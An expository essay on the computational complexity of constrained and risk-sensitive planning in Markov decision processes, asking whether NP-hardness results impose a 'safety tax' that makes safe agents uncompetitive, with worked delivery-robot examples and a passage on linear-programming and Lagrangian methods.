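# Whether planning hardness makes risk-averse and constrained AI agents uncompetitive

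## Planning problems, safety constraints and the costs of safety

In the theory of sequential decisions, planning means working out in advance what an agent should do in every situation it may meet. In the simplest version, the only goal is the highest average reward. Designers who want a safe agent usually add requirements, such as keeping some kind of damage within a limit or preferring a steady result to a gamble with the same average. Computer scientists have proved that each of several such requirements makes planning harder in a precise mathematical sense. If that difficulty carries over to working systems, safe agents will plan more slowly or less well than agents without the requirement, and may lose to them wherever the two compete. The question is whether it does, and whether the resulting handicap is large enough to matter.

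Suppose a delivery robot makes two deliveries per shift and can take a crowded or a quiet corridor for each. The crowded corridor is fast and earns 10 per trip, but one trip in ten ends in a collision. The quiet corridor earns 4 and never leads to a collision. Without a safety constraint, the best plan is to take the crowded corridor twice and earn 20. If the operator sets a budget of at most one collision per shift, the right choice for the second trip depends on whether the first ended in a collision.

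### Planning without constraints

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (where the robot is, which parcels it still carries), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. Many MDPs also have a horizon, a fixed number of steps after which the process ends. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

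A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy uses only the current state, a Markovian policy uses the state and the time step, and a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, define each of these classes as contained in the next. A policy can also be deterministic, specifying one action, or randomized, specifying probabilities from which the action is drawn.

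An agent that maximizes only expected reward gains nothing from memory or randomness. Tossing a coin to choose between two actions yields the average of their values, which cannot exceed the higher value. Memory doesn't help because the current state already contains all the information relevant to the future. Some deterministic Markovian policy is therefore optimal, and a simple algorithm called backward induction finds it.

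The algorithm starts at the last step. Nothing follows that step, so the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, and the algorithm records that reward as the state's value. One step earlier, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, and those values are already in the table. The algorithm repeats this until it reaches the first step. In symbols:

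V(h, s) = max over a of [ r(h, s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(h+1, s′) ]

V(h, s) is the most the agent can expect to collect from step h onward if it is in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best action in a given state generally changes with the time step, as *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. For example, a robot with one minute left in its shift has no reason to start a ten-minute trip.

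With S states, A actions and H steps, the algorithm fills H × S table entries, compares A actions for each entry, and sums over up to S next states for each action. Its running time is therefore of order H·S²·A, the figure in McMahan (2024), *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion elementary operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Checking the deterministic Markovian policies one by one would be infeasible, since there are 10 to the power of 100,000 of them.

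Processes without an end point need a different method. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, describe how to write a discounted MDP as a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Known algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of bits in the table's entries, but according to the paper, they run extremely slowly in practice. Both methods assume that the planner has the full table of states, which would be astronomically large in many real tasks.

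### Three kinds of constraint

A constrained MDP gives each action a cost, separate from its reward, and sets a budget for the total cost. Because the total is random, "within budget" can be defined in several ways, and the robot that always takes the crowded corridor meets only some of those definitions.

- An expectation constraint limits the average total cost. This robot averages 0.2 collisions per shift, far below the budget of one.
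- A chance constraint limits the probability that the total exceeds the budget. The robot has two collisions in one shift out of a hundred, so it passes if the operator tolerates a 1% risk and fails if the operator tolerates 0.5%.
- An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within budget at every moment of every possible run. The robot fails, because a run with two collisions is possible.

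*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) is the first formal study of the anytime version. Its example is a car on a long trip, where fuel burned is the cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and refuelling is a negative cost. The car needs fuel at every point of the trip, so having enough on average or buying more later is not sufficient. An almost-sure constraint, which McMahan treats as a separate case, applies to every possible run but limits only the final total. It would allow a route on which the tank runs dry halfway, as long as later refuelling brought the total back within budget. Where costs are never negative, as with collisions, the almost-sure and anytime versions are equivalent.

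Under an anytime constraint, a robot may need to remember past collisions to act optimally. With a budget of one, the robot should take the crowded corridor first, then take it again only if the first trip went without a collision. This earns 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 19.4 on average. A robot that keeps no record of collisions can use the crowded corridor only once, and earns 14. McMahan and Zhu prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large even in a problem of this size, with one state, two actions and two steps. They also prove that a deterministic policy is always enough if it tracks the running total.

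Under an expectation constraint, by contrast, a randomized policy can earn more than any deterministic one. Suppose the operator drops the anytime rule and requires an average of at most 0.15 collisions per shift. The robot can take the crowded corridor on the first trip and toss a coin to decide whether to take it again on the second, which meets the limit exactly and earns 17 on average. The best deterministic policy averages 14.6. Oddly, it takes the crowded corridor a second time only after a collision, because collisions are rare enough to keep the average within the limit.

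An expectation or chance constraint cannot simply replace an anytime constraint. McMahan and Zhu show that a policy that is optimal under an expectation or chance constraint can exceed an anytime budget by an arbitrarily large amount, and that shrinking the budget until the overruns stop can lose almost all of the reward.

### Risk measures

An agent can also be cautious about reward. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing with one that pays 50 for certain. Both pay 50 on average, but most people choose the certain 50. A planner that maximizes expected reward is indifferent between them, so a designer who wants it to share the common preference has to replace or supplement that objective.

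A risk measure condenses a distribution of returns into one number that gives weight to the bad outcomes. For example, a larger robot might have a daily return of 100 with probability 80%, 60 with probability 15%, and −100 with probability 5%, when it breaks something expensive. The right-hand column of the table shows the same case with an accident ten times as bad and everything else unchanged.

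| Measure | Accident returns −100 | Accident returns −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 84 | 39 |
| Variance | 1,984 | 57,019 |
| Value-at-risk, 10% | 60 | 60 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 10% | −20 | −470 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A planner that uses it typically maximizes the mean minus some multiple of the variance. Variance is easy to calculate for a known distribution, but this objective penalizes outcomes above the mean as much as outcomes equally far below it.

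Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile of the return. At the 10% level, it is the lowest return for which the chance of doing that badly or worse reaches 10%. In the table, the chance of −100 is only 5% and the chance of 60 or less is 20%, so the VaR is 60. Setting a floor under the VaR limits the probability of a return below that floor, which is why Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, also call a VaR constraint a "chance constraint". They recommend it where failure is one definite event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. Its weakness is that VaR does not depend on how bad the returns below the quantile are, so it stays at 60 in the table however bad the accident becomes.

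Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages over the whole of the worst fraction. Half of the worst 10% of days are accidents at −100 and the other half are days at 60, so the average is −20. There is an equivalent definition, which matters for planning because it turns the average over a tail into an ordinary maximization:

CVaR = max over η of [ η − (1/α) · E[max(η − X, 0)] ]

Here X is the return and α is the fraction, 0.1 in this case. The maximum lies at the VaR. Setting η = 60 gives 60 − 10 × (0.05 × 160), which is again −20. (Signs vary between authors. Chow and colleagues work with costs, so their bad outcomes sit in the upper tail, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz reverse the sign so that a higher number means more risk.)

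A designer can ask the agent to maximize one of these measures, or to maximize the mean while keeping the measure above some floor. Backward induction does not generally work for either objective. It works for the mean because total reward is a sum, so its average splits into the average reward now and the average reward later, but risk measures in general do not split this way. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) describes the failure of dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes backward induction, as the main challenge of risk-sensitive MDPs.

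### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in at most a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. An algorithm whose work doubles with each added item needs about 10³⁰ steps at n = 100, compared with 10,000 for one that takes n² steps.

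NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. The usual example is the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether any selection from a list of items weighs at most W and is worth at least V. Checking a selection only requires adding up its weights and values, but finding one that works may require searching through a great many combinations.

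A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). According to the results McMahan collects, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard under each of the three kinds of constraint above.

NP-hard problems still vary a good deal in how hard they are, partly because of how complexity theory measures the size of a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that a number's size is its count of digits, and that short numerals can stand for enormous quantities. For example, 60 binary digits are enough to exceed the age of the universe in seconds. A well-known algorithm for the knapsack problem fills a table with a row for each item and a column for each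 possible total weight. With 100 items and a limit of 1,000, the table has about 100,000 cells. If the limit has 20 digits, the problem is still short to write down, but the table has at least 10 to the power of 21 cells. Such an algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning polynomial in the size of the numbers and not in their number of digits. The same growth affects a robot that tracks its accumulated damage. If it counts in whole euros up to 100, it has 101 running totals to plan for, and if it counts in cents it has 10,001.

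Some problems, called strongly NP-hard, stay NP-hard even when every number in them is small. One example is bin packing, the task of fitting objects of various sizes into as few boxes as possible. Unless P = NP, no pseudo-polynomial algorithm solves these problems, so counting in coarser units does not make them easy.

A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) is an algorithm that accepts any error tolerance ε and returns a solution within that tolerance of the optimum, in time polynomial in both the problem size and 1/ε. The knapsack problem has one, which rounds the numbers to shrink the dynamic-programming table. Halving the error tolerance then multiplies the running time by a modest factor. Strongly NP-hard problems generally have no FPTAS (the exceptions are problems whose objective can take enormous values).

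All of these terms describe the worst instance in a class. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry defines running time as the maximum over all inputs of a given size, so a few hard inputs are enough to make a whole class hard. According to the introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* (2020), if P ≠ NP, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem is wrong or slow on some inputs. Those need not be inputs that anybody cares about. The standard example is clustering, the sorting of data points into natural groups. Nearly every way of posing it as an optimization problem is NP-hard, yet practitioners do not regard it as especially difficult. *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions* (2015) makes the general point that an NP-hard problem may have algorithms that solve every instance likely to occur in practice. A hardness theorem about constrained planning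 therefore does not establish how long any particular robot will need.

### The safety tax and its parts

A safety tax, or alignment tax, is any extra cost of a safe system compared with an otherwise similar system without the safety measure. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, counts developer time, computing power and lost performance among these costs. It describes a range from no tax, which leaves no reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the maximum tax, which makes the safe version useless.

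Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something), development taxes (effort and money spent on alignment) and time-to-deployment taxes (delay). He made the distinction in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a December 2022 post in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

For planning, it is more useful to divide the costs of safety by cause. Value forgone is the reward that even a perfect planner gives up by respecting the constraint or avoiding the risk. Planning overhead is the extra computation or data needed to find a good policy. Approximation loss is the further reward lost when the planner finds a good permitted policy but not the best one.

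The robot with the anytime budget shows all three. The best unconstrained policy earns 20 and the best permitted one earns 19.4, so the value forgone is 0.6. To find the 19.4 policy, backward induction must treat "one collision so far" and "none so far" as separate states on the second trip, which means three table entries where two were enough before. That one entry is the planning overhead. A planner that skips it and ignores past collisions finds the policy worth 14, for an approximation loss of 5.4. Overhead and approximation loss trade off against each other, since more computation usually buys a better plan. (An unconstrained agent in a large environment will also settle for an approximate plan, so a fair comparison sets one agent's loss against the other's.)

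Leike proposed measuring performance taxes in computing power, so that a model that needs twice the computation at the time of use to match its unaligned counterpart has a tax of 100%. This works for approximation loss but not for value forgone, because the robot cannot earn more than 19.4 under the budget, however much computation it uses.

Only planning overhead and approximation loss come from the hardness of planning, so a constraint can greatly reduce reward without making planning harder. Suppose the operator cuts the collision budget to zero. The robot must now use the quiet corridor both times and earns 8, which is 60% less than it would earn without the constraint. Yet planning is easier than in the unconstrained case, because one of the two actions is no longer allowed. The 60% loss is therefore an effect of the rule itself and is not evidence of hardness. A constraint can also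 reduce reward very little and still make planning hard. A delivery firm whose damage budget rules out one job in a hundred may give up very little revenue, but choosing which jobs to drop can still be a knapsack problem.

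## The argument that safe agents face a harder planning problem

The case that the hardness of planning handicaps safe agents has four steps.

1. If a table lists all the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP, a planner can maximize expected reward in polynomial time.
2. Adding a common safety constraint, or replacing the average with a common risk measure, makes the problem NP-hard.
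3. An agent with such a constraint or risk measure therefore needs more computation than an agent without one, or settles for a worse plan.
4. Where the two compete, the agent without the limits therefore wins.

Nobody appears to have set out all four steps of the argument in one place. Complexity theorists proved the results behind the first two, mostly without considering which agents would outcompete others. The last two steps apply the idea of a safety tax to those results. Backward induction establishes the first step, so the discussion starts with the second, where the proofs vary considerably in what they cover.

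### Avoiding variance

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) studies an agent that wants a high average reward and a low variance. It proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given MDP has a policy whose mean reward is at least a given value and whose variance is at most another. The proof is a reduction, which translates every instance of a problem already known to be hard into an MDP, so a fast planner for those MDPs would also solve the known problem quickly.

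The known problem in this case is number partition, the task of deciding whether a list of positive integers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. For example, the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 adds up to 10, so each group must add up to 5.

The list becomes a planning problem in which the agent starts in a state with no choice to make. Half the time the process ends immediately, with a total reward of zero. Otherwise the agent passes through six more states in a fixed order, one for each integer. In the first of these it can choose to gain or lose 3, in the second to gain or lose 1, and so on down the list.

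An agent that maximizes expected reward has almost nothing to work out, because it can make each choice by comparing two numbers without looking at the rest of the list. It gains at every state and ends up with 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for a mean of 5 and a variance of 25.

Now suppose the variance must be zero, so that the total is the same on every run. Half of all runs end at 0, so the six choices must also add up to 0. The integers that the agent gains must therefore have the same sum as the integers that it loses. One solution is to gain the 3 and the first 2 and lose the rest:

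3 − 1 − 1 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 0

A zero-variance policy exists exactly when the list of integers can be split equally. A planner that could always determine whether such a policy exists could therefore always determine whether the list can be split equally.

For this list, 10 of the 64 combinations of gains and losses work, and a person can find one in a few seconds. A list of 100 integers has about 10³⁰ combinations. If the integers are long enough, every known method has a running time that grows exponentially with the length of the list in some cases.

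The theorem covers randomized and history-dependent policies as well as simpler ones that use only the state, the time and the running total. A randomized policy may mix several combinations, but each one it ever plays must add up to zero, or the variance would be positive. Any single run through the six states would therefore reveal a valid split. Memory doesn't help because the states come in a fixed order with fixed rewards, so the agent's record of the past contains only its own earlier choices. The theorem is therefore stronger than the corresponding result for expectation constraints, where a planner that may randomize can find the optimum by linear programming.

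It is hard to imagine a designer requiring zero variance, which in the example makes the agent give up its entire average reward of 5. The proof can rest on this special case because an algorithm for the general problem would have to handle it too. But because the case is so extreme, the theorem doesn't show how hard it is to plan under a moderate limit on variance in an ordinary environment.

### Policies that ignore the running total

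An agent that cares about variance usually needs to know how much reward it has collected so far. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a small example in which the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it knows the first reward, it can choose the opposite and always finish with exactly 1. If it ignores the first reward, its total varies whatever it does. (They also note an odd consequence: an agent that has had unexpectedly large rewards early on may deliberately seek losses later, to bring its total back to the usual level.)

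Keeping track of the total enlarges the planning table. Avoiding this by considering only policies that depend on just the current state and the time makes the problem strongly NP-hard.

The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-satisfiability. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses with three conditions each, such as "x₂ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₅ is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of truth values meets at least one condition in every clause.

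In the corresponding MDP, a random first step either ends the process with a total reward of zero or takes the agent to a state for one of the clauses. There the agent picks one of the clause's three conditions. It receives +1 if the condition requires its variable to be true and −1 if false, then moves to that variable's state, where it chooses a final reward of +1 or −1. Because some runs end immediately at zero, zero variance again requires every run to total zero, so the second reward must always cancel the first.

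An agent that remembers its first reward can do this trivially by choosing the opposite reward second. An agent that ignores the running total has to choose the same reward in a variable's state regardless of which clause it came from. Suppose it always chooses −1 in the state for x₂. It can then safely arrive there only from clauses satisfied by x₂ being true, because arriving from a clause satisfied by x₂ being false would give −1 twice. If it always chooses +1, the reverse holds. The choice in each variable's state therefore assigns the variable a truth value, and the assignment must meet at least one condition in each clause. Randomizing in a variable's state does not help, because the second reward would then sometimes fail to cancel the first.

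Every reward in this construction is 1, 0 or −1, so rounding the rewards to coarser units could not make the problem easier. But the partition example is hard only because it can contain integers with many digits. For the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the running total always lies between −10 and 10, so a planner can track it with at most 21 table entries per state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that when rewards are whole numbers, a backward recursion over such a table determines in pseudo-polynomial time whether zero variance is possible. They found no exact algorithm of this kind for other variance limits, but they give an approximate one.

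Variance is an obstacle because linear programming requires quantities that are linear in how often the agent visits each combination of state and running total. Variance equals the mean of the squared total minus the square of the mean total. The mean and the mean square are both linear in these visit frequencies, but the square of the mean is not.

They advise against using policies that ignore the running total, because these perform worse and are also harder to find. That seems right, and it means a sensible designer would not have to solve the strongly NP-hard version of the problem.

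### Cost budgets

Planning under a limit on a running total, such as motor wear, is hard because it contains the knapsack problem. Suppose a robot is offered three optional jobs in turn, and each job wears its motors by a known amount.

| Job | Reward | Wear |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 5 |

The wear budget is 10. The best deterministic policy, which accepts or declines each job outright, takes the second and third jobs for a reward of 10. If the budget applies only to average wear, a randomized policy can do better by always taking the first job and taking the second with probability 0.8. Its average wear is 10 and its average reward is 11, but its actual wear is 11 on four runs out of five, which exceeds the budget.

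A planner that can randomize can in effect accept fractions of jobs, which makes the problem easy. It sorts the jobs by reward per unit of wear and accepts them in that order until the budget runs out. Without randomizing, it has to find the best combination of whole jobs, which is the knapsack problem. Under expectation constraints, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, but finding the best randomized policy is not. McMahan (2024) dates the hardness proof to nearly 25 years earlier.

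A designer can therefore avoid this particular difficulty by allowing randomness. McMahan gives several reasons to prefer deterministic policies, which are predictable, easier to implement and easier for other agents to coordinate with. Most passengers, for example, would not want a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. These are safety considerations too, so the hardness does affect some safe agents, but it comes from ruling out randomness as much as from the budget.

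Anytime constraints make planning harder. McMahan and Zhu prove that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that a computer can check quickly) even with one state, two actions, and non-random, whole-number rewards and costs. The proof uses the same construction as the job example, with the agent taking or leaving one item at each time step. The rewards and costs change from step to step, so a single state can represent a list of items. If they can't change, the hardness proof needs more states than time steps.

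Randomness does not help under an anytime constraint. If a randomized policy stays within the budget on every run, the agent can replace each random choice with the outcome that leads to the highest expected reward. The resulting deterministic policy also stays within the budget and earns at least as much. The policy that took the second job with probability 0.8 violates an anytime constraint because most of its runs end over budget.

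McMahan and Zhu also describe when the difficulty disappears. Their algorithm includes the running cost in the state and then plans as usual. It takes polynomial time if the precision of the costs, roughly the number of digits needed to write them, grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size. A robot's wear, recorded on a scale of 0 to 100, easily meets this condition.

With two or more anytime constraints, finding any permitted policy is NP-hard. Suppose a robot with two arms has to complete six jobs, which cause wear of 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, the same integers as in the partition example. It chooses an arm for each job, and each arm has a wear budget of 5. The total wear is 10, so the robot can finish within both budgets only by splitting the wear evenly between its arms. Any permitted policy, however poor its reward, therefore solves the number partition problem.

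This matters for the third step of the argument because the planner can't save computation by accepting a worse plan, as it usually could. A bad permitted plan is as hard to find as a good one, and McMahan and Zhu conclude that no efficient algorithm can guarantee near-optimal reward in general if the budgets are strict. However, many real agents have an option that the two-armed robot lacks. If the robot could decline jobs, declining all of them would use none of its budgets and would always be permitted, so the planner would at least have a permitted plan to start from.

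### Constraints on probabilities

In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor study a planning problem in which an agent tries to reach a target total reward with at least a given probability. Their motivating example is a driver on the way to the airport, who cares much more about catching the plane than about the average length of the journey. They claim that the problem is NP-hard for policies that use only the state and time, policies that also use the running total, and policies that use the full history, with or without randomization in each case.

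The proof also uses the knapsack problem, representing an item's weight as a risk of failure. At each step, the agent can skip an item or take its value. If it takes an item of weight w, it survives with probability 1/2ʷ and otherwise suffers a loss so large that it can't reach the target. If it takes items of weight 2 and 3, its survival probability is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32 = 1/2⁵. Multiplying the probabilities adds the weights, so requiring a survival probability of at least 1/2ᵂ limits the total weight to W. The target total corresponds to the minimum value required in the knapsack problem.

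This construction has a technical weakness, because the proof works only if the planner's input may contain probabilities written as powers of two. Writing out the probability 1/2ʷ in full takes about w binary digits, so large weights make the MDP far longer than the knapsack problem it came from. Small weights keep the MDP short, but they also make the knapsack problem easy.

Later work supports the conclusion without relying on that proof. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies planning under one or more constraints, each requiring some quantity to meet a threshold with at least a given probability. For example, a driver might want to arrive within 30 minutes on half of all days and within 45 minutes on 95% of them, while keeping fuel consumption below some level on most days. The difficulty of planning depends heavily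 on what the thresholds apply to.

| Quantity | One constraint | Several constraints, one quantity | Several quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average (upper limit) | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Largest amount in any single step | Polynomial | Polynomial | PSPACE-hard |
| Total until the agent reaches a goal | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Discounted total, with a small margin of error | NP-hard | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |

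PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger, so PSPACE-hardness is a stronger hardness result than NP-hardness. The third row is the closest to the driver's problem and to the robot's damage budget. Randour and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable when there are several totals whose steps can be positive or negative, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance, however long it runs.

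However, the same paper shows that for every quantity in the table except the discounted total, the running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP when the constraints are fixed. The exponential growth comes from adding constraints or writing the thresholds with more digits. Randour and colleagues observe that in most applications there are few constraints and the model is large. On this account, an agent that moves to a bigger warehouse with the same safety rules would not face an exponential increase in planning time.

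As with paired anytime constraints, even checking whether any policy satisfies a chance constraint is hard. Xu and Mannor point this out for an agent that maximizes expected reward while reaching a target total with some minimum probability. A planner therefore can't start with a permitted policy and improve it, unless one is already known. If rewards are whole numbers, tracking the running total again gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm.

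The hardness of maximizing value-at-risk (VaR) follows from the same problem. The VaR at the 10% level is above a target exactly when the chance of ending at or below the target is less than 10%. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* states this equivalence as a lemma and uses it to turn VaR maximization into a series of problems about the probability of missing a target. An algorithm that could maximize the VaR of a total reward could therefore also decide whether some policy reaches a given target with a given probability.

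The paper also cites an earlier proof that optimizing VaR is NP-hard, but that proof concerns a single choice, so it isn't evidence about planning. The difficulty is also specific to the VaR of total reward. If the agent instead cares about the VaR of the reward it receives at a typical moment in the long run, planning involves solving a series of ordinary MDPs.

### Agreement about goals

A different kind of lower bound sometimes appears in discussions of the cost of alignment. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, that have to agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns a number to every state of some task. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates of each objective's expected value differ by at most ε, with high probability. Nayebi's result is that in some cases the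 number of bits they have to exchange is at least of order

M · N² · log(1/ε)

In the example behind the proof, each agent holds a private whole number, and the objective is a scaled sum of all the numbers. If one agent sends another fewer than about log₂(1/ε) bits about its number, too many possibilities remain for their estimates to match. Nayebi multiplies this minimum by the number of pairs of agents and the number of objectives.

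The amount of communication required is small unless M or N is very large. Five agents with ten objectives and a tolerance of one in a thousand would need roughly 900 bits, less than a full text message. The factor N² also looks doubtful for this example, since the agents could pass a running total down a line and send the result back, which takes about 2N messages instead of one exchange for every pair. The communication required would still grow with the number of agents and objectives. The abstract of the later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), claims only that there are overheads that no amount of computing power can avoid once either number is large enough.

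This result differs from the others because it would hold even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent could solve every NP-hard problem above immediately, but the bound would still apply because it counts bits sent between agents, not steps of calculation. Conversely, a robot whose operator has already fixed its collision budget has nothing left to negotiate, yet its planning problem is exactly as hard as before. The communication needed to reach agreement is therefore part of the safety tax but not of the planning overhead.

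For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi also gives far larger figures, which grow exponentially with the number of task states. These figures are upper bounds on the time one particular procedure takes, and a better procedure might finish much sooner.

### From hardness to handicap

The first step of the argument has been proved only for MDPs small enough to fit in a table. It also assumes that the rival agent has no constraints, which is rarely true. The standard example of an anytime constraint is a limited fuel supply, which restricts a reckless car as well as a careful one. If both agents must plan under a resource constraint, both face an NP-hard problem even without a safety rule. The safety rule may add a second constraint, which in the worst case makes it hard to find even a permitted plan, but the rival's problem is not easy either.

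The second step holds for many combinations of constraint and policy, but not for safety rules in general. Forbidding an action outright makes the table smaller. A limit on average cost makes the problem NP-hard only if the agent must also be deterministic, and a percentile constraint on a long-run average does not make it NP-hard. A designer can therefore sometimes avoid a hard problem by choosing a different rule, though that rule may describe what safety requires less accurately.

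The inference in the third step is much less secure. The theorems concern worst cases, so a safe agent is at a disadvantage only if it meets hard instances in its work. The partition and knapsack proofs depend on numbers whose length grows with the size of the problem. A list of 100 jobs becomes hard in this sense when the robot's wear figures have about 30 digits each, and no sensor measures wear that precisely. If wear is recorded in whole units up to 1,000, tracking it makes the planning table at most about a thousand times larger. That is a real overhead, but it doesn't double with each additional job.

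The constructions that use only small numbers are harder to dismiss. The clearest case above is the agent that must keep its variance at zero while ignoring its running total, which can be fixed by letting it track that total. An agent with many separate safety rules is more worrying, because tracking a total for each rule multiplies the size of the table by the number of values each total can take. Five budgets with 101 levels each would turn every state into about ten billion states.

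The theorems also don't measure how large the handicap is when there is one. An NP-hardness proof is compatible with a planner that takes 10% longer on typical tasks or one that takes a million times longer. It also leaves open how much reward the agent would lose by stopping early with a good but suboptimal plan. McMahan's approximation scheme is directly relevant to that question for deterministic policies.

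None of the proofs includes a second agent, so none supports the fourth step. Whether a slower or slightly worse planner loses depends on how much slower or worse it is, how much a better plan is worth in the given market or contest, and who bears the losses when the less careful agent has an accident.

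## The reply that randomized policies and Lagrangian methods are tractable

If the constraint is a limit on average cost, planning is no longer NP-hard once the agent is allowed to randomize. Planners can then use a linear program, or add a penalty for cost to the objective and solve a series of ordinary unconstrained problems. This reply works only if the designer can accept some randomness and a limit that holds only on average, and both conditions are open to objection.

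Suppose a robot makes one trip. The safe route earns 5 and has a cost of 0. The fast route earns 10 and has a cost of 1. The operator requires an expected cost of at most 0.4. A deterministic robot has to take the safe route and earns 5. A robot that takes the fast route with probability 0.4 has an expected cost of exactly 0.4 and earns 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on average.

### Planning with visit frequencies

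*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) points out that backward induction cannot find the second policy because it produces only deterministic policies. The budget also makes the cost the agent may incur in one state depend on the cost it incurs in all the others, including those it reaches only on other runs.

The linear program chooses frequencies instead of actions. Its variables q(h, s, a) are the probabilities that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. Together they form the policy's occupancy measure. The planner solves:

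maximize Σ q(h, s, a) · r(h, s, a)

subject to

- Σ over a of q(1, s, a) = the probability of starting in s
- Σ over a of q(h+1, s′, a) = Σ over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) · q(h, s, a)
- Σ q(h, s, a) · c(h, s, a) ≤ B
- q(h, s, a) ≥ 0

The first two lines are the flow constraints, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) states in the same form. They require the agent to start where the process starts and to visit each state exactly as often as its earlier actions lead there. The third line is the budget, which limits the average total cost to B, where c is the cost of an action. Reward, cost and flow are all linear in q, so this is an ordinary linear program.

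Its solution is a list of frequencies, and the agent needs a policy. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the conversion:

π(a | h, s) = q(h, s, a) / Σ over b of q(h, s, b)

If the agent is in some state at step 3 on 20% of all runs, and takes the fast route from there on 5% of all runs, its policy there is to take the fast route with probability 1/4. For processes without an end point, *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) uses a similar program in which q measures the discounted time spent on each state and action.

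The two-route example has only two variables, q(safe) and q(fast), which are the frequencies of the two routes. They must add up to 1, q(fast) can be at most 0.4, and the planner maximizes 5 · q(safe) + 10 · q(fast). The solution is q(safe) = 0.6 and q(fast) = 0.4, for a reward of 7.

Randomization makes the problem easy because it makes the set of possible plans convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible plans is also a possible plan. An agent with two policies can toss a coin before it starts and follow one of them throughout. Each of its visit frequencies is then a weighted average of the frequencies under the two policies. The conversion formula turns this average into a single policy with the same expected reward and cost. In a linear program over a convex set, any plan that can't be improved by a small change is optimal.

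If the policy must be deterministic, only one action in each state can have a positive frequency. In the example, this leaves only two points, "always safe" and "always fast". The number of such points can grow exponentially with the number of states, and picking the best one within the budget can amount to a knapsack problem.

The linear program has H·S·A variables and H·S + 1 constraints, not counting the requirement that frequencies be nonnegative. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a million variables and 100,001 constraints. Solving it takes polynomial time, but much more computation than backward induction on the same table.

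The solution usually contains very little randomness. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set. With one budget, the number of positive frequencies at a corner of this program's feasible set is at most one more than the number of states the agent can reach, counting each time step separately. The agent therefore needs to toss a coin in at most one state at one time step. Each further budget adds at most one more coin toss.

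### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method removes the budget and charges the agent for cost instead:

L(π, λ) = reward(π) − λ · (cost(π) − B)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, maximizing L is an ordinary planning problem in which each action earns r − λc, and backward induction solves it. The dual function d(λ) is the maximum value of L for a given λ.

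For any nonnegative multiplier, the dual function gives an upper bound on the best reward the agent can get under the constraint. This is because a policy within the budget has cost(π) − B at or below zero, so the multiplier term never lowers its reward. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound.

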